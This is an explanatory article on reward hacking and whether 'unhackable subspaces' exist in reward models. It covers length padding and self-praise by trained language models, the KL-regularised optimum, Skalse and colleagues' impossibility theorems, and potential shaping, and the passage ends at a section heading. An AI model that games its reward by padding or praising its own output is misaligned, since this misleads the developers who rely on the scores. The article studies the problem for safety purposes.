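# Unhackable subspaces in reward models

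## What it means for a direction to be unhackable

A reward model is a neural network that assigns numerical scores to an AI system's responses, as a stand-in for human judgments of their quality. Developers use these scores to train a language model to produce higher-scoring responses. The scores contain errors, and a language model can raise its scores by exploiting those errors instead of writing better responses, which researchers call reward hacking. An unhackable subspace would be a set of directions, in the reward model or in the language model's behaviour, along which this exploitation cannot happen. The phrase is not an established term. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions "unhackable" when no change of behaviour raises one and lowers the other. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses "hacking subspace"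 for directions to remove from a reward model. Any claim about an unhackable subspace therefore has to state which space the directions belong to and what holds along them.

### Padding as an example

Answer length is one example. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to score higher under an eight-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Its average answer on the AlpacaEval benchmark grew from 737 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,993. AlpacaEval measures how often an automated judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer, corrected for the judge's bias towards length. On this measure, the model's win rate fell from 40.1 to 33.9 percent. On Arena-Hard-Auto, without a length correction, its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. In another run, Li and colleagues multiplied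 the reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to the other answers sampled for the same prompt. Answers in that run averaged 859 tokens and the AlpacaEval win rate was 44.1 percent, which suggests that most of the extra text in the ordinary run did not improve the answers.

In the creative-writing experiments of *Writing-Zero* (2025), a language model trained against a scalar reward model padded its writing by appending justifications and praise of its own text. This padding had a mean length of 417, compared with 125 for a model that had only imitated examples.

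In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in earlier models. They sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. On WebGPT, a collection of questions that call for long answers, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2 percent of the gain in reward came from anything other than length. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, 53 percent did.

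However, answers can become longer and better at the same time. When Li and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-8B in the same way, its answers doubled in length, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 50.2 to 53.5 percent. Newer reward models may also err in the opposite direction, against verbose answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that Li and colleagues used, on school mathematics problems with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. Several of the newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was verbose. *What Broke & Why* (2026) traces one kind of padding to the training loss, because averaging the loss over tokens favours verbose correct answers over concise ones regardless of the reward model.

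### From comparisons to a score

The policy is the rule that chooses actions, in this case the language model, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. The true reward u(x, y) is the quantity people want to increase, which they usually can't observe directly. The proxy reward r(x, y) is the measurable score that training uses in its place. In the example above, u is the usefulness of an answer and r is the output of the reward model. The length-controlled win rate is a second proxy, which was harder to raise by padding answers.

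Most reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of pairwise contests:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a probability of one half of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises it to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If longer answers won somewhat more often because they tended to contain more information, the network can fit many of the choices by scoring length itself. Singhal and colleagues found that the WebGPT comparisons favored longer answers only slightly, but the scores of the reward model trained on them had a correlation of 0.72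 with length. The model predicted the annotators' choices just 61.5 percent of the time.

Inside the network, the computation ends in a simple step. The network turns the prompt and response into a vector h(x, y) of d numbers, its last hidden state, and a final linear map, the reward head, turns this vector into the score:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here w is a fixed vector of d weights. Everything nonlinear happens before h, so once h is known, the score depends on a single weighted sum.

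### How training puts pressure on the score

Training a policy on r alone would push it towards whatever response scores highest, however strange. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the language model as it stood before this stage of training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the standard objective as follows:

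maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate, and β sets the price of separation. For a single prompt one can solve this directly. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, makes r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] the same constant for every response. Rearranging gives the optimum:

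π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The optimal policy is thus the reference policy with each response reweighted by its score. Suppose the reference policy gives a concise answer 90 percent of the time and a padded one 10 percent of the time, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 1.5. With β = 1, the padded answer's share rises only to about 15 percent. With β = 0.1, the same half-point error multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148, and its share rises to 94 percent. Two responses with equal scores keep the odds they had relative to each other under the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

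Best-of-n selection applies similar pressure without any training. The reference policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the output. One baseline in Singhal and colleagues keeps the longest of eight samples, which is best-of-n with length as the score.

Both methods explain why a reward model with good average accuracy can still fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that optimisation can concentrate on the responses where the reward model's error is large and positive. These responses may be rare in the audit distribution (the fixed set of prompts and responses used for testing) but common in the policy-induced distribution (the prompts and responses that arise once the policy has changed).

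### Visit counts

A policy can also act over many steps, passing through a series of states and taking an action in each. Skalse and colleagues describe such a policy by its visit counts F(s, a): the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The value J of the policy is its expected total discounted reward. Since a total over time steps does not change if one groups the steps by state and action, the value is

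J(policy) = Σ r(s, a) F(s, a) = r · F

A language model that answers one prompt is the special case in which the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. Its visit count for a pair (x, y) is the probability of prompt x times the probability that the policy answers x with y.

This identity makes value linear in the visit counts. When a policy changes, its value changes by r · (F′ − F), where F′ − F is the policy displacement. In the padding example with β = 0.1, the displacement moves 0.84 of probability from the concise answer to the padded one. The proxy value rises by 0.42, while the true value falls by 0.17 if the true rewards are 1.0 for the concise answer and 0.8 for the padded one. Both calculations use the same displacement with different reward vectors.

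### Three places where a direction can lie

With finitely many prompts and responses, a reward function is a vector with one score for each prompt-response pair. A direction b in this space is a change to the scores themselves, from r to r + b. Here, "optimisation cannot increase the proxy along b" means that b gives every policy the same bonus, so no policy gains an advantage from it.

A reward shift b(x) that depends only on the prompt is an unhackable direction. Lamparth and colleagues point out that adding it leaves the KL-regularised optimum unchanged, because the factor exp(b(x)/β) multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt and cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The shift also cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so it cannot be inferred from comparisons. With N prompts and M possible responses to each, these shifts form an N-dimensional subspace of the NM-dimensional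 reward space, leaving N(M − 1) dimensions. This matches a lemma in Skalse and colleagues that the visit counts of an open set of policies vary in |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, for |S| states and |A| actions.

Multiplying all scores by a positive constant preserves the ranking of every pair of responses, but it can change how often the policy produces each one. Doubling r has the same effect as halving β. In the example with β = 1, doubling r would raise the padded answer's share from 15 to 23 percent.

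A direction v in the space of hidden states is a way the hidden state h can change. For example, Fein and colleagues estimate a length direction by subtracting the average hidden state of concise correct answers from that of verbose correct answers. Moving h by an amount t along v changes the proxy score by t(w · v), where w is the reward head's weight vector. Moving either way along v therefore cannot raise the score exactly when w · v = 0. *HARVE* edits the reward head to make this product zero for a chosen v.

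The algebra holds for every vector h, but a policy can change h only by changing its text, which usually moves h in many directions at once. If training uses the score directly, the proxy value of a policy is w · m, where m is the average of h over the policy's prompts and responses. This average hidden state plays the role that visit counts play in the general identity. But developers often transform the score first. Li and colleagues subtracted the score of a reference answer and passed the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends. After this step, changes to h that don't affect a response's score still don't affect its reward, but the average hidden state no longer determines the proxy value.

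A direction can also be a change in policy, measured in visit counts or in the expected value of some feature such as length. The proxy rises along this change when the product of the change and r is positive. A direction can also be a change in the model's parameters. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the difference between a language model's weights before and after some training and splits it into ranked components by singular value decomposition. It derives a trusted subspace from a short period of training on clean data, then restricts later updates to that subspace. The proxy is supposed to rise inside it, hopefully because the policy has become better at the task. Weights affect behaviour nonlinearly, so no identity like J = r · F guarantees this, and the argument has to rest on experiments.

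### Invariance and safety

A subspace that contains a direction also contains its reverse. If the proxy changes linearly and cannot rise in either direction, it cannot change at all. Taken literally, "optimisation cannot increase the proxy along it" therefore means that the proxy is constant throughout the subspace.

A scalar head with a nonzero weight vector w assigns the same score to any two hidden states that differ by a vector orthogonal to w. Those vectors form the null space of the head, which has dimension d − 1, where d is the size of the hidden state. The forum post *do reward models encode what their labels claim* gives 4,096 as the size of the last hidden state in ArmoRM, an open reward model. ArmoRM has 19 heads, but a single scalar head on a state of that size would have a null space of 4,095 dimensions, even if its weights were random. We therefore can't judge hackability from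 the size of the null space and need to look at which directions it contains.

A change in the hidden state can leave the score the same and still make the answer worse. Suppose that one hidden-state direction c tracks correctness and another, l, tracks length, with w · c = 2 and w · l = 1. Neither direction lies in the null space, but −c + 2l does, since −2 + 2 = 0. An answer can therefore lose one unit of correctness and gain two of length with no change in score. Moving along −c + 2.1l raises the score by 0.1 while making the answer less correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes the same problem in terms of equivalence classes. A proxy compresses many different behaviours into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score.

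Placing l in the null space would be more useful. The optimal policy would then keep the reference policy's odds between two answers that differ only along l, and padding would not increase the reward. But the reward would also lose any real information that length carries, and Singhal and colleagues allow that longer answers may sometimes be more informative.

A direction is safe if the proxy rises along it only when the true reward does not fall. Invariant directions meet this condition trivially, because the proxy never rises along them. A constant reward function also meets it. Skalse and colleagues note that such a function is unhackable with respect to any other reward, but it gives a policy nothing to learn. A safe subspace is useful only if it also contains a direction along which the proxy and the true reward rise together.

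Invariance and safety require different evidence. Anyone with access to w can check invariance in the hidden states by computing a product. Safety involves the true reward, and it has to hold for the responses that the optimised policy will write. The measurements of length bias show how much the choice of responses can matter. The reward model behind the 1,993-token answers belongs to a generation of models that Fein and colleagues mostly found to penalise verbosity when tested on a different kind of prompt.

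Combining safe directions can also produce an unsafe one, whereas combining invariant directions cannot break invariance. If w · v = 0 for two directions, it holds for every combination of them. But if people care about correctness and are indifferent to length, moving along c raises both the proxy and the true reward, while moving along l raises the proxy and leaves the true reward unchanged. Each direction is safe on its own, but a policy that can move along both can choose −c + 3l, which raises the proxy by one point and makes the answer less correct.

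## The case that no useful proxy is unhackable across all policies

In the example with correctness and length, the proxy and the true reward never conflicted when only one of the two changed, but a policy could trade one for the other in a way that raised the proxy and lowered the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy allows such trades. If a policy can vary all its action probabilities freely, and the true reward is not the same for all policies, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

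### Hackable, trivial and equivalent rewards

The definitions are relative to an environment and a set of policies Π. The environment consists of finitely many states and actions, the probabilities of starting in each state and of moving between states, and a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the values of a policy π under two reward functions R₁ and R₂. The pair is hackable on Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

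J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable otherwise. A reward is trivial on Π if every policy in Π has the same value under it. Two rewards are equivalent on Π if they rank its policies in the same order, ties included.

Equivalent rewards are always unhackable, and so is any pair in which one reward is trivial. Other unhackable pairs might exist because the definition allows one reward to tie two policies that the other ranks strictly. Skalse and colleagues call R₂ a simplification of R₁ if it keeps all of R₁'s ties, reverses none of its strict rankings and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie. A non-trivial simplification would be useful as a proxy that leaves out some of what people want but is still safe to optimise.

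Unhackability is not transitive. Two rewards that share a simplification may be hackable with respect to each other, even though two simplifications of the same reward are not. Developers therefore can't show that a new proxy is safe by checking it against an older proxy that passed the same test.

### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for the rooms cleaned. Suppose the true reward is 1 for every room ([1, 1, 1]) and the proxy leaves out the kitchen ([1, 1, 0]). The robot has eight deterministic policies, one for each combination of rooms, and on these eight the pair is unhackable. To raise the proxy value, the robot has to clean at least one more room out of the attic and the bedroom. This adds at least 1 to the true value,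 and skipping the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true value cannot fall.

If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic then has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 2.

A proxy can also ignore differences in the rooms' importance. With a true reward of [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable on the eight policies, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. With a true reward of [1, 1.5, 3], the same proxy is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together. Skalse and colleagues conclude that omissions are harmless here if the omitted details together matter less than any detail that remains. They found no simple rule for more general cases, which require comparing the sets of rooms directly.

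The pair [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its proxy value is 0 and its true value is 1. If it instead cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, its expected proxy value and expected true value are both 0.5, so switching to this policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The deterministic robot could gain proxy value only in steps of a whole room, which was always enough to make up for a lost kitchen, but a robot that acts at random can make arbitrarily small gains.

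### Mixing the best and worst policies

The same result holds for non-stationary policies, which can choose actions based on the whole history so far rather than only the current state. Skalse and colleagues give a short proof that, for these policies, every unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards is equivalent.

Suppose that R₁ and R₂ are non-trivial and unhackable on the set of all non-stationary policies. Then some policy maximises both J₁ and J₂. To see why, let π₁ maximise J₁ and π₂ maximise J₂. If neither policy maximised both, π₁ would have the higher J₁ and π₂ the higher J₂, so R₁ and R₂ would be hackable. By the same reasoning, some policy minimises both J₁ and J₂. Call the common maximiser π* and the common minimiser π⊥.

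Next, toss a biased coin at the start and follow π* throughout with probability λ, or π⊥ throughout with probability 1 − λ. A policy with access to its history can reproduce the behaviour that results from this coin toss, so the mixture π_λ belongs to the set. Its value under each reward is

J(π_λ) = λ J(π*) + (1 − λ) J(π⊥)

Neither reward is trivial, so both values rise strictly as λ goes from 0 to 1. For any policy π, there is therefore exactly one mixing probability α at which π_α has the same value as π under R₁, and exactly one β at which π_β has the same value as π under R₂.

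Suppose α is smaller than β, and let δ be the midpoint between them. Then π_δ has a higher J₁ than π, because δ exceeds α, and a lower J₂, because δ is below β. This makes the pair hackable, which contradicts the assumption. Taking α larger than β leads to the same contradiction, so α = β for every policy. Both rewards then rank policies by the same number α, so they are equivalent, and J₂ is a positive multiple of J₁ plus a constant.

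The robot example illustrates how to find a hackable pair of policies. Under both rewards, the best policy is to clean everything and the worst is to clean nothing. Consider a mixture that cleans everything with some probability and nothing otherwise. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 out of a possible 3, so it matches the mixture's true value when that probability is 1/3. Its proxy value is 0, so it matches the mixture's proxy value when the probability is 0. At the midpoint, 1/6, the mixture has a higher proxy value than cleaning only the kitchen (1/3 compared with 0) but a lower true value (1/2 compared with 1).

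### Theorem 1

This proof does not work for stationary policies, because a policy without memory cannot make a random choice once and stick with it. In Skalse and colleagues' hallway example, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means picking a direction at random and keeping to it, but a stationary policy that averages their action probabilities picks a new direction at every step.

Their Theorem 1 shows that two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent or hackable on any set of stationary policies that contains an open set, which is a mild condition. A set of policies is open if every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of any policy in it gives another policy in the set. For example, the policies that take every action with positive probability form an open set.

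In an open set of policies, every small displacement within the |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions of the visit counts corresponds to some change of policy. The rest of the proof is geometry, which one can shorten as follows. Only the part of a reward vector that lies in this displacement space affects how the reward ranks policies. Take these parts for R₁ and R₂ and scale each to length 1, which is possible because neither reward is trivial. Call the results a and b. If they differ, consider a small displacement along a − b:

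a · (a − b) = 1 − a · b > 0

b · (a − b) = a · b − 1 < 0

The displacement raises J₁ and lowers J₂, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must have a = b, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order, including those outside the open set. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that two rewards order the policies identically only if the angle between their projections onto this space is zero.

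For the robot, the calculation can use the probability of cleaning each room. Scaled to length 1, the proxy is about (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the true reward is about (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Subtracting the true reward from the proxy gives a direction with more cleaning in the attic and bedroom and much less in the kitchen. If the robot cleans the kitchen 40 percentage points less often and each of the other rooms 9 points more often, the proxy value rises by 0.18 and the true value falls by 0.22, both measured before scaling.

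A coarse marking scheme has the same problem. Suppose a language model can give a poor, an adequate or an excellent answer, with true rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, and the proxy gives 0 to the poor answer and 1 to the other two. A policy that gives the poor and the excellent answer half the time each has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. Switching to always giving the adequate answer raises the proxy value to 1 but lowers the true value to 0.4. The proxy is therefore hackable, even though it never scores a worse answer above a better one.

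### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Skalse and colleagues consider two ways of excluding policies that training is unlikely to produce, and neither avoids the theorem.

Suppose we consider only policies whose proxy value is within some margin ε of the best possible, because a good learning algorithm would reach that range. For the robot, the best proxy value is 2, and a margin of 0.1 is fairly small. Cleaning the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen has a proxy value of 2 and a true value of 2. Cleaning the whole house 95 percent of the time, and nothing otherwise, has a proxy value of 1.9 and a true value of 2.85. Both policies are within the margin, but switching from the second to the first raises the proxy value by 0.1 and lowers the true value by 0.85.

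Alternatively, suppose the policy must take one particular action with at least 99 percent probability in each state. A robot that does nothing 99 percent of the time and cleans the kitchen 1 percent of the time has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 0.01. If it instead does nothing 99.5 percent of the time and cleans the attic 0.5 percent of the time, both values are 0.005. The switch raises the proxy value and lowers the true value, so the pair is still hackable, although the loss in true value is only 0.005.

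Each restricted set contains a small region in which all the action probabilities can vary, which is enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem also applies to the set of policies within a fixed, nonzero KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every response some probability. It fails to apply only if a restriction prevents the probabilities from varying in some directions or leaves only isolated policies.

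### Reward changes that no policy can exploit

Some errors in a proxy are harmless whatever the policy does. Assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and add the following term to the reward:

b(s, a) = γ E[Φ(next state)] − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted terms add up, on average, to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

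Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Because the policy does not choose its starting state, this term changes every policy's value by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that adding rewards derived from a potential function preserves the optimal policy, and that any other change to the reward, apart from positive linear transformations, may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one knows more about the environment. They studied reward shaping, where developers add rewards to help an agent learn faster, and traced some of its well-known failures to added rewards that do not come from a potential.

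A small environment from Skalse and colleagues shows the cancellation. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, each of which moves the agent to the state with the same number. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. If state 0 has a potential of 0 and state 1 has a potential of 1, the extra reward is 0.5 for moving from state 0 to state 1, −1 for moving back, −0.5 for staying in state 1 and 0 for staying in state 0. An agent that starts in state 0, moves to state 1 and stays there receives 0.5 and then −0.5 at every later step. After discounting, the later rewards add up to −0.5, so its total is 0, the same as if it had never moved. Starting from state 1, every policy has a total of −1.

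These shaping terms account for all the directions in reward space that no policy can affect. A reward function has |S||A| components, and visit counts vary in |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. A direction is trivial if it is orthogonal to every displacement, which leaves

|S||A| − |S|(|A| − 1) = |S|

dimensions. A potential consists of |S| freely chosen numbers, and different potentials give different shaping terms when γ is below 1, so they fill the whole space. In the two-state environment, two of the four dimensions are trivial. A constant bonus c for every action is one of these terms, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts |S| − 1 dimensions of reward vectors that leave every policy's value exactly unchanged. The constant bonus, which moves all values by the same amount, supplies the last dimension.

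The formula for b averages over next states because the next state may be random. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that a reward function that depends only on the current state and action cannot always express a shaping term for each individual transition. In a deterministic environment it can, since the action fixes the next state. Text generation is an example if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Shaping can then move reward from one token of a response to another. If finished texts have a potential of zero and there is no discounting, shaping changes a response's total reward only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

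In one-turn language-model training, the episode ends after a single response. If the potential is zero after the end, the shaping term is b(x, y) = −Φ(x), the prompt-only offset from the previous section. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that this offset also cancels from rankings of more than two responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) accordingly shows only that its class of rewards contains the true reward up to such an offset, which is enough for some reward in the class to give the correct preference probabilities.

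Errors along these directions are safe, but the directions are useless for training because they carry no information about which response is better. An offset matters only if someone compares raw scores across prompts, for example to discard training examples below a fixed score.

By Theorem 1, an unhackable proxy must be a non-negative multiple of the true reward plus a trivial term, so the unhackable proxies span at most |S| + 1 dimensions. With 1,000 prompts and 100 possible responses to each, the reward space has 100,000 dimensions, and the unhackable proxies lie in a subspace of 1,001 dimensions. Almost any small error in a proxy's scores moves it out of that subspace.

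The multiple also has to be the same for all prompts. Suppose that two prompts are equally common and that each has a good answer worth 1 and a bad answer worth 0. The proxy gives the same scores, except that it gives the good answer to the first prompt 2. This proxy ranks the answers to each prompt correctly, and a policy that maximises it gives only good answers. But suppose one policy gives the good answer 30 percentage points more often than another on the first prompt and 50 points less often on the second. Its proxy value is 0.05 higher, but its true value is 0.1 lower. A reward model can therefore predict the winner of every comparison between answers to the same prompt and still be hackable on the set of all policies.

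### Finite sets of policies

The results are more favourable if the policy set is finite, as with the robot's eight deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that for any reward R₁ and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, some non-trivial reward R₂ is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it.

The proof changes R₁ gradually until it becomes −R₁, which reverses every strict ranking. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse. At the first new tie, no ranking has reversed yet, so the reward there is unhackable with respect to R₁. It is not equivalent to R₁, because it ties two policies that R₁ ranks strictly. The path must avoid trivial rewards, since otherwise all the policies might become tied at once.

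*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that such a path does not always exist. With only two policies, a reward is trivial if it is orthogonal to the displacement between their visit counts. The trivial rewards then form a hyperplane with R₁ on one side and −R₁ on the other, so every path crosses it. The same happens with more policies if their visit counts all lie on one line, because every reward then ranks the policies in order along the line, in the opposite order, or all equal. The corrected theorem requires visit counts that do not lie on a line. Three policies with such visit counts give two independent displacements, so the trivial rewards no longer separate R₁ from −R₁.

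*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the correction as minor, but the padding example falls under the excluded case. With one prompt and two possible answers, all policies lie on a line between "always concise" and "always padded". A non-trivial proxy is then equivalent to the true reward if it scores the better answer higher, and hackable if it scores the worse one higher.

The theorem allows R₂ to be only slightly simpler than R₁. In the two-state environment, reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 strict orderings of the four deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues found by computer that each of the 12 has a non-trivial simplification that ties two policies, but that tying any three also ties the fourth. Visit counts in this environment vary in only two dimensions, and tying three policies imposes two independent conditions on the reward, so only rewards that value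 all four policies equally can satisfy both.

Simplifications are harder to find than unhackable pairs because they must also preserve the true reward's ties between policies. By Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 3, a non-trivial simplification exists only if the displacements between tied policies span at least two dimensions fewer than the visit counts do. For the robot, the vectors that record which rooms it cleans span three dimensions. The true reward [1, 1, 1] ties the attic with the bedroom and the bedroom with the kitchen. The displacements between these tied policies span two dimensions, only one fewer than three, so no non-trivial simplification exists. Any reward that keeps the ties must give all rooms equal weight. The proxy [1, 1, 0] does not, so it is not a simplification, even though it is unhackable on the eight policies.

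By contrast, the true reward [1, 1.5, 2] gives each of the eight policies a different value, and the proxy [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of it. Both proxies become hackable once the robot can act at random.

### Gradients

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on value being linear in the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the theorem differently, because it mainly studies errors in an agent's model of how the environment behaves, and value is not linear in those errors. Its proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities and therefore has a gradient, the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase.

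In one lemma, an open set of policies contains a hackable pair if J₁ increases and J₂ decreases along some direction v at a single policy π in the set. The proof compares π + εv with π − εv. For small enough ε, the difference in each value between these policies is close to 2ε times its slope along v, so π + εv has the higher J₁ and the lower J₂. The proof requires no knowledge of the optimum.

Another lemma covers the case in which no direction raises J₁ while lowering J₂. If the two gradients point the same way wherever both are nonzero in the open set, the rewards are equivalent on the whole policy set, even if the ratio of the gradients' lengths differs from policy to policy. Together the lemmas give Theorem 1. If the gradients are not parallel at some policy, some direction v has slope 1 for J₁ and slope −1 for J₂. If they point in opposite directions, moving along the gradient of J₁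 raises J₁ and lowers J₂. Otherwise the rewards are equivalent.

However, training may not follow a harmful direction even when one exists. Gradient ascent on the proxy moves along the proxy's gradient, and a small step changes the true value in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. In terms of the robot's cleaning probabilities, the proxy's gradient is (1, 1, 0) and the true value's is (1, 1, 1). Their dot product is 2, so each step also raises the true value, even though the pair is hackable. Training would end with the attic and bedroom always clean and the kitchen as clean as it was at the start.

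This depends on the robot having time for every room. Suppose it can clean only one room a day and the kitchen is worth 3. To raise the proxy [1, 1, 0], it must take days away from the kitchen, and each day taken lowers the true reward by 2. Skalse and colleagues cite related work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who assumed increasing opportunity costs and decreasing marginal utility and showed that a proxy based on only some of the relevant features can drive the true reward arbitrarily low.

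### Objections to the definition

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical but "particularly strict", and applies it to a comparison with a reference policy.

Part of the trouble is that the definition is symmetric. It counts a behaviour with low proxy value and high true value as evidence of hackability, just like the reverse. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The proxy would miss the benefit, but training on it is very unlikely to find this behaviour. They worry more about simple behaviours of the same kind. A policy might show these early in training and lead developers to trust the proxy, then lose true reward as optimisation continued.

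Considering only sequences of policies along which the proxy rises does not remove the symmetry, because any hackable pair already forms such a sequence, from the policy with the lower proxy value to the one with the higher. A less strict definition would need assumptions about which policies training visits and how often. Skalse and colleagues chose not to make such assumptions because the behaviour of optimisers is hard to predict. They mention a simulated running robot that learned a cartwheeling gait and exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

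Hackability thus means that hacking is possible, but doesn't tell us how often it occurs. In experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), which Skalse and colleagues summarise, optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. We should expect that some hackable proxies won't be hacked during a given amount of training.

The definition also does not depend on the size of the loss. Against a true reward of [1, 1, 1], the proxy [1, 1, 0.99] is hackable, but a policy change that raises the proxy value cannot lower the true value by as much as 0.01. More generally, if the proxy value of every policy is within η of its true value, a change that raises the proxy value cannot lower the true value by more than 2η. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only if the true values differ by more than some threshold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a similar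 threshold for errors in models of the environment.

For a reward model, the bound on the loss holds if every response the policy might give has a score within η of its true reward. Average accuracy on an audit distribution does not establish this, since one badly overrated response is enough to break the bound.

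## The case that a safe subspace exists if the policy's movement is restricted

The impossibility theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to sets of policies whose action probabilities can all vary, at least slightly. If developers hold certain combinations of these probabilities fixed, a useful proxy can rank all the remaining policies exactly as the true reward does. The argument is an elementary derivation from the identity J = r · F. Its weakness is that developers need to know something about the proxy's error to choose what to hold fixed.

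### Moving at right angles to the error

Write the proxy r as a positive multiple of the true reward u plus an error e:

r = c·u + e, with c > 0

If two policies differ by the displacement d = F′ − F, their proxy values differ by

r · d = c(u · d) + e · d

When d is orthogonal to e, the last term is zero and the proxy value changes by exactly c times the change in true value. If d is orthogonal to e for every pair of allowed policies, the proxy and the true reward rank those policies identically, ties included. This happens exactly when the expected total error, e · F, is the same for every allowed policy. A policy may still produce overrated responses, but it can't gain by producing more of them.

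For the cleaning robot with true reward (1, 1, 1) and proxy (1, 1, 0), taking c = 1 gives the error (0, 0, −1). The displacements orthogonal to this error are those that don't change how often the robot cleans the kitchen. If the robot must clean the kitchen on exactly 40 percent of days, it can raise the proxy only by cleaning the attic or bedroom more often, which raises the true value by the same amount.

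Changing c changes the error and therefore the restriction. With c = 1/2, the error is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), so kitchen cleaning has to rise by as much as attic and bedroom cleaning combined. Each restriction is safe on its own, but allowing policies that satisfy either one is not. Cleaning the attic 30 percentage points more often satisfies the first restriction and raises both the proxy value and the true value by 0.3. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen each 20 points more often satisfies the second, and raises the proxy value by 0.2 and the true value by 0.4. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy value but lowers the true value, so developers have to use a single value of c throughout.

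The condition e · d = 0 is a single linear equation, so imposing it for a known error removes one dimension of movement. If developers know only that the error lies in some m-dimensional subspace, they can require d to be orthogonal to the whole subspace, which removes at most m dimensions. With 1,000 prompts and 100 possible responses to each, displacements span 99,000 dimensions, so ruling out a 50-dimensional error subspace leaves at least 98,950 dimensions for the policy to move in.

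The restriction removes fewer than m dimensions from the policy's movement if the error subspace includes reward changes that no policy can exploit, such as shaping terms. If rewards can also depend on the next state, a second change, S′-redistribution, is harmless too. It moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. *STARC* (2023), which develops measures of the difference between reward functions, shows that the two kinds of change together form a linear subspace. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they are the only changes, apart from positive scaling, that preserve the order of all policies.

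The number of remaining dimensions is a poor measure of how useful they are. If the error subspace contains the true reward, every allowed displacement has u · d = 0 and the policy cannot improve on the true reward. This happens when the proxy is the opposite of the true reward. With r = −u and c = 1, the error is −2u, and moving at right angles to it changes neither the proxy nor the true reward.

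### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

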